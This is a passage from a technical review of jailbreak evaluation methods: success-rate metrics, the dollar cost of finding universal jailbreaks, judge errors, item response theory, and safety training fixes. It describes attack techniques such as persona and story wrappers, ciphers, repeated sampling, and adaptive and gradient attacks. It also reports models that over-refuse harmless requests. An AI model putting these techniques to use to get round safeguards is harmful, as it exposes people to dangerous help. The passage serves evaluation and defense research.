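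Two of the other attack metrics describe how well an attack carries over to other models. If an attack succeeds at rate α on the model it was made for and η on another, the transfer ratio is η/α. The concentration index uses the success rates α₁ to α*ₙ* on *n* models:

concentration = Σᵢ (αᵢ / Σⱼ αⱼ)²

With ten models, this score is 0.1 if an attack works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. The 13 attacks scored between 0.11 and 0.16, so none depended on the weakness of a single model. Xu and colleagues also measure how far successful prompts shift the model's internal activity compared with failed ones.

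Their stability metric is harder to interpret. It is the standard deviation of an attack's success rates, and low values count as stable, so an attack that always fails gets a perfect score.

For defenses, they measure the share of successful attacks that the defense prevents. If the success rate is α without the defense and α′ with it:

defense success rate = (α − α′) / α

They also record the extra computation a defense needs and any loss of performance on ordinary tasks. One defense, which screens prompts using the model's internal activity, prevented at least 96% of successes for 11 of 13 attacks on Mistral-7B, but only 32% and 20% for the other two. An attacker who noticed this would switch to one of those two, so the average over all the attacks would overstate the protection.

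The choice of attack also affects how models rank. Averaged over the 13 attacks, the success rate was 16.8% against o1-mini, 23.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 23.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. With the most successful attack on each model, the rate was 64.0% against Gemini, 68.5% against o1-mini and 79.5% against Claude.

### The price of a reusable jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures an attacker's effort in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) reports the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The five domains were chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber, with 72 requests each.

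The researchers assembled 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, and generated 1,000 random combinations. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Each combination first faced eight requests per domain, and those that worked on at least half moved on to 24 new requests. Combinations that again worked on at least half then faced all 72. These were the results for the four main models:

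| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

A jailbreak counts if it is universal in at least one domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that an attack costing $58 worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain. The technical report contradicts this, as it found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

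The four models faced the same attacks, but in the first round Claude and GPT ran at medium reasoning effort and the other two at high. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference can't explain why Claude and GPT did better. The tests also covered each company's whole service, including its filters. Claude's service blocked every plain request before the model wrote anything, so those results don't show how the model would have responded.

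An automated judge missed 23.6% of the successful answers in a human-labeled sample. If it missed them evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to register as 75%, so the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher and the cost lower. In biology the judge missed a third, so even a jailbreak that always worked would register at only 67% on average. The misses must be uneven in practice, because the judge identified ten biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of any for Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Missed jailbreaks are less of a concern for Claude and GPT, because people who read 200 randomly chosen answers from slightly older versions found no successful jailbreaks.

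### How the dollar figures are calculated

The $58 and $278 figures are the money spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also model an attacker who needs only one, tests each candidate briefly, and pays for a full test only if the candidate looks promising:

cost = *c* × [*K*₁ + *s*(*K*₂ − *K*₁)] × (*n*/*W*) × *r*

Here *c* is the average price of an attempt, *K*₁ is the number of attempts in the brief test (8), *K*₂ is the number in the full test (103), and *s* is the average chance that a candidate passes the brief test. *W* is the sum, over all *n* candidates, of each one's chance of passing both tests, so *n*/*W* is the number of candidates the attacker expects to try. The factor *r* raises the cost if the successful candidates are near-copies of one another.

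For example, suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, 10% of candidates pass the brief test, one in 100 passes both, and *r* is 2. The attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate on average, so the total cost is $0.02 × 17.5 × 100 × 2 = $70.

Outside biology, this method gives costs of $102 to $206 per domain for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. The estimates depend heavily on the method: for Grok in the cyber domain, the announcement gives $24, while the formula gives $206. Without the brief test, Grok's median cost across the domains rises from $164 to $925. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

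Where they found no universal jailbreak, they used the rule of three and calculated the cost as if about three candidates had worked. This gives a lower bound on the cost of $14,200 with 95% confidence. The bound is the same for Grok in biology as for Claude in every domain, so it seems to reflect the size of the search more than the strength of any one model's defenses.

### What a price can and cannot bound

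A successful search gives an upper bound on the cost of the cheapest attack, because a cheaper one may exist. For Grok, the bound is $58 for someone who already has FAR.AI's tools, and other attackers would first have to build or obtain similar ones. Skill can lower the cost considerably, since 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 6.3% of the random ones.

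The $14,200 figure is a lower bound only on the cost of this kind of random search, so another kind of attack could be cheaper. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They note that such methods can work especially well against the most robust models, where fixed prompts tend to stop making progress. The tests therefore omitted the attacks most likely to break Claude and GPT, and FAR.AI warns that its result does not certify either model as secure.

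Prices can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. If a company doubled what it charges per token, the estimated cost of breaking its model would double too. Only the first person to find a universal jailbreak pays that cost, because anyone who gets a copy can use it for almost nothing until the company blocks it.

The cost also doesn't show how much an attacker would gain. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed rating jailbreaks by the capability they provide, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. A $58 jailbreak that yields textbook chemistry would matter less than a $5,000 one that gives expert help with a weapon.

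### Why this is still a metric

FAR.AI's figures come from attacks, but the random search used the same 1,000 combinations, pass marks and method for calculating the cost for every model. The models' replies determined which combinations went on to the next round, but the researchers didn't use those replies to write new combinations. Another laboratory with the same tools could repeat the search and expect a similar cost.

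A fully adaptive attack can also produce a metric if the tester fixes the search procedure and budget in advance and records the effort spent on every request, including those where the attack fails. The resulting curve shows how well each model resists that procedure. An expert's improvised attack is harder to standardize, because a second expert might need half the time. Testers can still use the hours as a measurement if they have several experts attack each model and report how much their times vary.

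## When can two success rates be compared?

People compare success rates to decide which of two models is safer or which of two attacks works better. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for a sound comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its quantity accurately.

Using the same procedure for both rates doesn't guarantee either condition. If a developer trains a new model on a public test set, the old and new models take the same test, but their scores don't measure the same thing. Two rates can also be comparable when the procedures differ. A tester who wants to compare toxic speech in English and French needs one definition of toxic speech but different prompts for each language.

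### Any of 392 answers against one

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who got harmful answers from a model by changing its sampling settings but not the request. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported a success rate of 0.89 for this method and 0.31 for Zou and colleagues' gradient attack, and concluded that their method was more effective.

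The two rates count success differently. For their own method, Huang and colleagues collected 392 answers to each request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and used a judge to decide whether that answer was harmful. For the gradient attack, they ran 500 search steps for each request, then collected one answer to the final prompt. So 0.89 is roughly an any-success rate over 392 answers, while 0.31 is a one-attempt rate.

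A fairer test would use 392 of the 500 prompts from the gradient search and count a request as a success if any of them worked. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest this comparison but don't report a result, so it's unclear whether the gradient attack would have done as well as the other attack.

They tested whether the sampling settings themselves made the models less safe by collecting 49 answers to each of 100 requests under every setting. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-attempt rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the any-success rate over 49 answers climbed as the temperature rose. The 7B model's one-attempt rate rose more clearly.

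The any-success rate can rise while the one-attempt rate stays the same, because a higher temperature spreads the risk over more requests. Suppose that at a low temperature, a model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never complies with the other 80. Both rates are 20%. At a higher temperature, it complies with the first 20 requests 80% of the time and the other 80 requests 5% of the time. The one-attempt rate is still 20%, but the any-success rate with 49 attempts per request is about 94%.

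Two research teams can also run the same attack under different conditions without realizing it. Beyer and colleagues ran the gradient attack on Llama-3.1-8B with five setups that a careful researcher might choose. They differed in the template around the user's message, the model's numerical precision, and the characters the attack could use. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt. A ten-point difference between two papers could therefore come from details that neither paper reports, and testing more requests would not remove it.

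Comparisons between topics have a similar problem. If a model answers more requests about adult content than about hate speech, it may be weaker on adult content, or those requests may have been milder. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. Comparing the rates would make sense if both sets of requests were samples of what real users ask, because the rates would then show which kind of harm is more common in practice.

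### Asking again as a baseline

Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They counted a method as successful on a request if any of about 50 attempts worked, but they tried each plain request, without a jailbreak, only once. Chouldechova and colleagues tried each plain request 50 times on Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the original study, at a temperature of 2.0. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the 160 requests. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88%, plus or minus four points, and most of the others had stayed below 60%.

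An attack that gets 50 attempts should therefore have to beat the plain request when it also gets 50 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also suggest a tougher baseline called Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to the request before each attempt.

The 83% figure probably overstates how often the model gave harmful help. A temperature of 2.0 is far above normal settings and tends to produce incoherent text. The judge was a classifier trained by Huang and colleagues, who had found that it sometimes flagged answers containing only placeholder tokens. When Nguyen and colleagues collected 100 answers to each plain request, this classifier flagged at least one answer as harmful for 80% of the requests, compared with 50% for a language model using StrongREJECT's rubric.

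Even a 50% baseline is hard to beat. Nguyen and colleagues also ran eight jailbreak attacks on the same Llama model, and none succeeded on more than 30% of requests under the same rubric. This shows how much of a high any-success rate could come from repetition, but not that the attacks were useless, because they had far fewer attempts, between 1 and 25 answers per request.

Researchers have to measure the baseline separately for each model. GPT-4o answered only 11% of plain requests within 80 attempts in Luo and Han's tests, so repetition explains much less of an attack's success on that model. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting two rates for plain requests, one with a single answer and one with as many answers as the attack gets. The difference between those two rates is the effect of extra attempts, and any further increase under the attack comes from changing the prompt.

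Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on testing AI systems, suggests estimating each prompt's own chance of success. Readers can then calculate the any-success rate for any attempt budget and compare two studies that used different budgets, as long as their other conditions match.

### When the base requests are not harmful

Measurement validity can fail when the test requests are harmless. In Chu and colleagues' study, models answered between 31% and 52% of the plain requests on the first try, and for some topics they answered 80% to 94%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. One asked how subscriptions to adult websites work, and another asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

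They then compared each of the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time, which prohibited, among other things, campaign material aimed at specific demographic groups. They found that answering would clearly break the policy for one request and clearly not break it for two. The other seven were borderline, often because the request asked whether the model *could* do something without giving the details it would need, so a model could reply "yes, tell me more" without producing any campaign material.

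Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time on this topic against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. But only one of the ten requests was a clear violation, so a model could refuse that one, answer the other nine, and the jailbreak would still have a 90% success rate. Llama 3 did refuse that request in the sample answers that Chouldechova and colleagues examined.

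Their classification is open to dispute. The policy also prohibited "facilitating" political campaigning, and on a broad reading of that word, most of the borderline requests would count as violations. Still, whether the set contains one valid request or eight depends on how the borderline requests are classified, which the success rate does not show.

Other test sets have the same weakness to a smaller degree. MultiJail, a collection of 315 requests in ten languages, is supposed to contain only harmful requests. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 rated 45 of them (14.3%) as benign or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card.

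Harmless requests in a test set can make an overcautious model look safer. Suppose two models both refuse every harmful request in a set that also contains 45 harmless ones. If the first model answers the harmless requests and the second refuses them, their attack success rates are 14.3% and 0%, even though the only real difference is that the second model over-refuses.

### How judge errors create false differences

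Suppose the true share of harmful answers is α. The judge catches some of them, and its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it flags. It also flags some harmless answers by mistake, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags. The harmful answers contribute TPR × α to the reported success rate, and the harmless ones contribute FPR × (1 − α). On average, the reported rate is therefore:

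E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe models can get different scores. Both models in their example give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. But it makes different kinds of mistake on each:

| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
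| Model G | 50% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60% |
| Model H | 50% | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46% |

The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge. A paper that reported only the judge's accuracy would give readers no way to notice.

False positives matter more when harmful answers are rare. With a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05, a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time gets a reported rate of about 5.9%, and a model that gives them 2% of the time gets 6.7%. The second model gives harmful answers twice as often, but its reported rate is only slightly higher.

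A tester who knows both error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For models G and H, this gives 50% both times. But the error rates have to come from the same kind of answers as the success rate. The published error rates of the MLCommons v1.0 judge don't, and putting them into this formula gives an impossible true rate of −42% under attack.

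### How much judges differ in practice

Judges make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an attack that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a rule-based judge. When a ChatGPT model judged the answers, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the models' ranking. Beyer and colleagues compared the HarmBench classifier with a StrongREJECT judge on more than five million answers. They found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models, even though the four models in the second comparison all derived from Mistral 7B.

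The same problem affects the automated scanners that companies use to look for weaknesses in their AI systems. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) found that replacing the judge could significantly change the reported success rate, even when the attacks and the model's answers stayed the same.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that automated judges do only slightly better than chance on answers to jailbreaks. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests, and had people label 6,642 answers. They compared these labels with the verdicts of four automated judges. By the paper's counts, people found 1,437 of the answers harmful, or 22%, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and unharmful answers.

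However, people labeled only answers that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the many obvious refusals, which any judge would get right, so the accuracy figures cover only a difficult subset. That may be why *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) was more favorable. It compared six judging methods on two sets of human labels and found that HarmBench and StrongREJECT both agreed strongly with people.

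The difficult subset still matters because a success rate counts only flagged answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. A reported rate of 60% with a precision of 50% would become 30%. This corrects for false alarms but not for harmful answers that the judge missed. The correction was especially important for Best-of-N because it can try up to 10,000 prompts per request, giving the judge thousands of chances to make a mistake.

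### Judges that react to wording

These differences arise partly because safety classifiers respond to how an answer is phrased. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) studied guard models, which are safety classifiers such as Llama Guard. One guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 out of 1. It gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", a score of 0.41, which is below the 0.5 needed to count as safe.

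Pinneri and Louizos collected answers to prompts from ToxiGen, a toxic-language dataset, and used a small language model to paraphrase the answers and remove paraphrases that changed the meaning. They then measured how often at least one paraphrase of an answer changed a guard model's classification from safe to unsafe or the reverse. For answers that the six guard models had confidently scored as safe, this happened less than 1% of the time. For answers confidently scored as unsafe, it happened 36% to 75% of the time, depending on the guard model.

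Those percentages count an answer if any of its paraphrases changed the verdict, so the chance that a single paraphrase changes it is lower. Some of the changes may also come from paraphrasing errors, since a 4-billion-parameter model both wrote and checked the paraphrases. Still, the pattern suggests that a harmful answer can escape detection because of its phrasing. If one model phrases its harmful answers more politely than another, the judge may have a lower true positive rate for the more polite model, as it did for model H.

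Unusual styles also caused false alarms. Pinneri and Louizos had answers rewritten in styles such as legal language or pirate talk. Among answers that each judge had confidently scored as safe, at least one rewrite changed the verdict for 6% with the larger Llama Guard and 19% with the larger Granite Guardian. Jailbreaks that use role play also make models write in unusual styles, so a judge may raise more false alarms on them than on plain requests.

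The researchers trained the guard models to score all paraphrases of an answer similarly. Training each model toward the average score made it more consistent but less accurate, because it drifted toward calling everything safe. A more cautious target, which usually leaned toward the lower scores, reduced the average rate of changed verdicts from 45% to 25% for the larger Llama Guard and from 28% to 9% for the larger Granite Guardian. Both also became about two points more accurate on a separate test. On the unusual styles, the trained models changed fewer verdicts on unsafe answers but more on safe ones, where Granite Guardian's rate rose from 19% to 27%.

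### Separating hard prompts from weak models

Even with a perfect judge, a success rate depends on how difficult the prompts were. Exam boards have the same problem when students sit different versions of a test, and they often use item response theory, a set of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together. In a safety test, the language model is the student, the prompt is the question, and a safe answer is a correct one. A common version is:

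P(safe) = σ(*a* × (θ − β)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

Here θ is the model's robustness, β is the prompt's difficulty, and *a* is the prompt's discrimination, or how sharply it separates robust models from weaker ones. When θ equals β, the model has a 50% chance of answering safely.

For example, suppose *a* is 1 for every prompt, and a model with θ = 1 is tested on easy prompts with β = −1. It answers safely 88% of the time, so the attack success rate is 12%. A more robust model, with θ = 2, is tested on harder prompts with β = 1. It answers safely 73% of the time, so the attack success rate is 27%. By success rate alone, the more robust model looks worse. Item response theory can put both models on one scale if the models and prompts overlap enough to show that the second set of prompts was harder.

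Zhang and colleagues used this approach to find out why models fail more often in some languages than in others. They tested 61 configurations of 16 base models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families on MultiJail, running most of the models at several temperatures. They collected ten answers to each request in each of ten languages, about 1.9 million answers in all. GPT-5.2 judged the answers, and on a sample of 300 it agreed with two of the researchers 93% to 97% of the time.

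Their version of the formula splits robustness and difficulty into parts:

P(safe) = σ(*a* × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

- θ is the model's robustness in English, and δ is how much that changes in another language.
- β is the request's difficulty in English.
- γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole.
- τ is any further difficulty that this particular request has in this particular language.

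Researchers had generally expected models to be less safe in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Javanese. That was often true of the GPT models, but 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the other languages explained only about 2% of Grok's answers. The 22 configurations come from a few distinct models, so the count makes the reversal look more widespread than it is.

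The τ values also helped find faulty test items. Among the 50 largest, Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations, such as one that turned a request about starting a car without its key into one about warming up a car. In a raw success rate, these would have counted as ordinary results for the language. But poor translation explained only about 1% of the overall variation in τ.

### What item response theory cannot fix

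The data alone can't show whether a language is hard or its requests happen to be hard. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues used English as the reference language, chose 40 requests that seemed to behave similarly in every language, and assumed that τ was close to zero for them. When they repeated the analysis with other reference languages, the lists of the 100 largest τ values overlapped far more than expected by chance but still differed considerably. Estimates of overall robustness are much more stable than those for single requests.

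The model's predictions were tested by hiding part of the data. When a whole language was hidden, the model could still distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones quite well, while methods based on each language's average rate did no better than chance. When a whole family of language models was hidden, a simple table of how often each request had failed in each language did slightly better than item response theory.

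Difficulty estimates can also depend on how the tester presents the question. *Measured or Real?* (2026) measured the difficulty of 2,365 science questions using 32 prompt configurations. For every model that did better than guessing, the reliability of the estimates was at most 0.65 with one configuration, but at least 0.85 with the average of all 32. Difficulty estimates for harmful requests could be similarly unreliable when a tester presents each request in only one way, although the questions in this study were not about safety.

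Anyone who summarizes robustness in a single score also assumes that safety is one trait. Zhang and colleagues found that this was roughly true of MultiJail, since models that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of behavior, using eight benchmarks and 192 models. One factor explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on a test of over-refusal, so an average of all the scores would reward models for refusing more.

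The third factor may partly reflect the judges. It is based on AdvBench and a set of health questions, the only two of the eight benchmarks that judged responses by phrase matching. Item response theory treats the judge's verdicts as correct, so a judge's bias against one model becomes part of that model's estimated robustness.

### Why small, imperfect tests persist

Many safety tests use between 50 and 500 requests. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if 75 of 150 requests succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, before counting the randomness of the model's answers. They want larger test sets but also present the case for small ones.

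Researchers use small tests mainly because large ones take too much computing power. With its usual settings, the gradient attack needs 256,000 runs of the model for a single request, so a test with thousands of requests would need more computing power than most universities have. Small tests also let researchers try ideas quickly, and they are enough when the effect is large. If an attack raises the success rate from 10% to 90%, 50 requests are enough to show that it works. But if two attacks succeed on 40% and 50% of 50 requests each, the margin of error on the difference is about 19 points, so the test can't show which is better.

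Choosing requests carefully can also make a small test more informative. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten requests, picked one at a time based on the model's earlier answers, could estimate its full score on several benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random requests. The advantage shrank as the tests grew, and with 50 requests, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Because these short tests estimate the full benchmark's score, any faults in the benchmark's requests or judge also affect the estimate.

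Beyer and colleagues defend imperfect judges, noting that language is too ambiguous for any set of rules to cover every case and that automated judges are the only practical way to grade answers at this scale. They add that other fields have advanced with flawed measurements. Image generators, for example, improved rapidly even though researchers criticized their standard metrics for disagreeing with human perception.

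This is a good argument for still using such tests in research, where other people can retest a promising idea later. It is weaker when a company uses a success rate to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, because the decision may depend on the rate itself and there may be no later test to correct it. A larger sample makes the estimated rate more precise, but it doesn't correct errors caused by invalid requests or a biased judge.

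### What a report must disclose

Chouldechova and colleagues say that researchers often define success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. Readers usually can't repair a bad comparison afterward unless they have detailed records. Combining their recommendations with those of Nguyen and colleagues, Beyer and colleagues and Stanford AIMS Lab, a report should include:

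- the base requests or their source, how the researchers selected them, and the policy that makes an answer to each one harmful
- whether the rate is a share of prompts or of base requests, and how the researchers combined multiple attempts
- the attempt budget, the rule for stopping, any helper models, and the attacker's access to the tested model
- the exact model version, system prompt, message template, sampling settings and limit on answer length
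- the success rate for plain requests, both with one answer and with the same number of answers as the attack
- the judge's version, instructions and threshold, with its error rates against human labels for each model and attack
- the margin of error, including uncertainty about the judge
- a record of every attempt, with harmful text removed where necessary

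## How are both kinds of test used to judge a safety fix?

A safety fix is a change, such as extra training or a filter, meant to make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably. To judge a fix, a developer runs the same tests on the model with and without it. The developer needs several kinds of test because a fix can improve one score without improving the others, or can make the model less useful.

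### What each test adds

Testing with plain harmful requests shows whether the fix strengthened or damaged basic refusals. These tests often can't distinguish a good fix from a mediocre one, because many models already refuse nearly all such requests. In *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, models trained with five variants of a method all refused about 99% of plain HarmBench requests, but they refused between 39% and 64% of rewritten SORRY-Bench requests.

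Testing on paraphrases that the developer didn't train on shows whether refusals still depend on particular wordings. Testing on attack types left out of training shows whether the improvement extends to unfamiliar attacks. Both tests can use fixed prompts, but an attacker will look for new prompts that get past the fix, so the developer also needs to test the changed model with an adaptive attack.

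In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defenses. One of these, Circuit Breakers, trains a model on examples of jailbreaks. They used reinforcement learning to train another model to write prompts against it, and the attack succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests. On a selection of their tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while people attacking by hand succeeded every time. The human figure combines the results of many participants in a competition with over 500 entrants, so it doesn't show that a typical person beats the automated search.

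Harmless requests that sound harmful show whether the fix causes over-refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 to refuse harmful requests. The training data also included about 22,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The attack success rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 85.7% to 1.4%, but refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, rose from 16.8% to 99.9%. The model also refused 95.8% of a set of school math problems.

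### Training a model to look past the wording

*Refusing Intent, Not Form* tries to avoid this by training a model to treat different versions of a request alike. The researchers took 250 harmful requests from AdvBench and 500 ordinary instructions. They put each one into seven kinds of wrapper (text that surrounds a request), such as a story, an academic project or a rule-breaking persona. All versions of one request form an intent group.

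The model learns to write out the plain request inside the wrapper, then give the response that the original model gave to that request. This response is a refusal for a harmful request and a helpful answer for a harmless one in the same wrapper.

The researchers developed this into two methods. WIFA-Boost adds a second round of training on the harmful requests and the harmless ones without their wrappers. A-GCRT instead penalizes the model for treating versions of a request differently. It gives each version *x* a score *s*(*x*), which is positive if the model leans toward refusing and negative if it leans toward answering. For a harmful request, the penalty is:

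penalty = variance of *s* within the group + max(0, *m* − mean of *s*)

The margin *m* is 5 in the main experiments. If three versions of request 1 score 4, 1 and −2, the variance is 6 and the mean is 1, so the penalty is 6 + (5 − 1) = 10. If all three scored −5, the variance would be zero, but the second term would be 5 − (−5) = 10. Without that term, a model could avoid the penalty by answering every version. For harmless requests, the second term pushes the mean down instead.

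### Where the improvement shrinks

The researchers tested both methods on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Here are the results for Qwen. The SORRY-Bench and HarmBench rows give the share of prompts that the model did not refuse, so lower is better in every row:

| Test | Original | WIFA-Boost | A-GCRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, HarmBench | 8.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Plain requests, SORRY-Bench | 33.6% | 18.9% | 36.6% |
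| Slang | 50.5% | 24.8% | 43.9% |
| Technical terms | 49.5% | 30.5% | 50.2% |
| Misrepresentation | 99.8% | 40.7% | 79.1% |
| Logical appeal | 100.0% | 76.8% | 90.7% |
| Attack success, 15 types not used in training | 48.3% | 9.5% | 16.8% |
| Attack success, adapted gradient attack | 64.0% | 8.0% | 32.0% |
| Attack success, adapted random search | 56.0% | 2.0% | 18.0% |
| Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench-Hard | 25.7% | 56.0% | 17.4% |
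| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 10.7% | 20.9% | 16.3% |

WIFA-Boost did better than the original model on every test with harmful requests, but it refused about twice as many harmless requests. A-GCRT resisted attacks much better than the original, but its results barely changed for slang and technical terms, the two styles closest to ordinary paraphrases.

Persuasion, especially logical appeals, remained the main weakness after training, even though the rate for misrepresentation fell more than the rates for slang and technical terms. Mistral still answered more than 92% of requests in either persuasion style after either kind of training.

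The researchers' headline SORRY-Bench score also includes a fifth style, the Caesar cipher. With A-GCRT, the average refusal rate over the five styles rose from 22.1% to 46.7%, and about 70% of that gain came from the cipher. When GPT-4o replaced Qwen2.5-72B as the judge of the same two models, the original model's measured refusal rate on cipher prompts rose from 10.2% to 97.7%, and the average gain over the five styles fell from 24.6 points to 11.2.

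Some of the 15 attack types are less new to the model than others. One is a variant of a persona template that the researchers used as a training wrapper, and the names of several others suggest similar templates. There are also exceptions to the average result. After A-GCRT training, Qwen still gave harmful answers to 54.0% of prompts from one attack, and WIFA-Boost raised the success rate of a cipher attack from 10.0% to 17.5%.

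Adapting the attack reduced A-GCRT's benefit but had little effect on WIFA-Boost's. Averaged over the three models, A-GCRT cut the success rate by 74% for the 15 attack types, 54% for the gradient attack and 57% for the random search. The corresponding cuts for WIFA-Boost were 79%, 81% and 74%. Both adaptive attacks are general methods, optimized separately against each model but not redesigned for this defense. An attack aimed at the step where the model restates the request might do better. The paper also gives no attempt budget for either adaptive attack, so their strength is hard to judge.

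A-GCRT's measured effect on over-refusal depended on the set of harmless requests. On Qwen, it reduced refusals on OR-Bench-Hard but increased them on XSTest. On Llama and Mistral, it did the reverse, although the XSTest improvements were under two points on only 250 harmless prompts. A developer who used just one of these sets could have reached the wrong conclusion about over-refusal.

Even the OR-Bench-Hard result for Qwen depends on the setting used. The researchers tried five settings of A-GCRT, and only one lowered refusals. The other four raised them to between 29.3% and 61.3%. They report choosing the successful setting before trying the others, which rules out picking the best of five, but a developer using the method on another model might choose a setting that raises refusals. Part of the drop may also come from the model refusing less in general, since its safety score on StrongREJECT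 fell from 96.7% to 92.4%.

### Testing new requests in a familiar format

Consistency training, a related approach, teaches a model to respond to a jailbreak as it would to the plain request inside it. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used it on models including Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. In one version, the model first answers the plain request, then learns to give the same answer to the jailbreak.

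Those answers stay fixed while the model changes. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this teaches the model to memorize surface features of the training data. In their method, the model writes a new answer to the jailbreak at each step of training. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then scores every token *yₜ* in that answer:

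δₜ = log *p*(*yₜ* given the jailbreak) − log *p*₀(*yₜ* given the plain request)

Here *p* comes from the model in training and *p*₀ from the frozen copy, and both also depend on the tokens already written. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of opening with an agreement and the frozen copy has a 0.5% chance. Then δₜ is log 100, or about 4.6, and training makes the opening less likely.

Han and colleagues trained on 100 HarmBench requests and tested on 100 others. The jailbreaks in both sets put the request into a role play or scenario. For the adaptive test, they trained a separate attacker against each model, let it make up to 40 attempts on each of 83 requests, and counted a request if any attempt worked. The table also shows scores on a math test:

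| Model | Training | Fixed jailbreaks | Adaptive attack | Math score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 31.6% | 95% | 89.2% |
| | Fixed answers | 0.0% | 16.9% | 87.6% |
| | On-policy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 37.8% | 100% | 80.8% |
| | Fixed answers | 4.1% | 12.0% | 57.4% |
| | On-policy | 0.0% | 1.2% | 59.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 36.2% | 94% | 90.6% |
| | Fixed answers | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.8% |
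| | On-policy | 1.1% | 0.0% | 88.4% |

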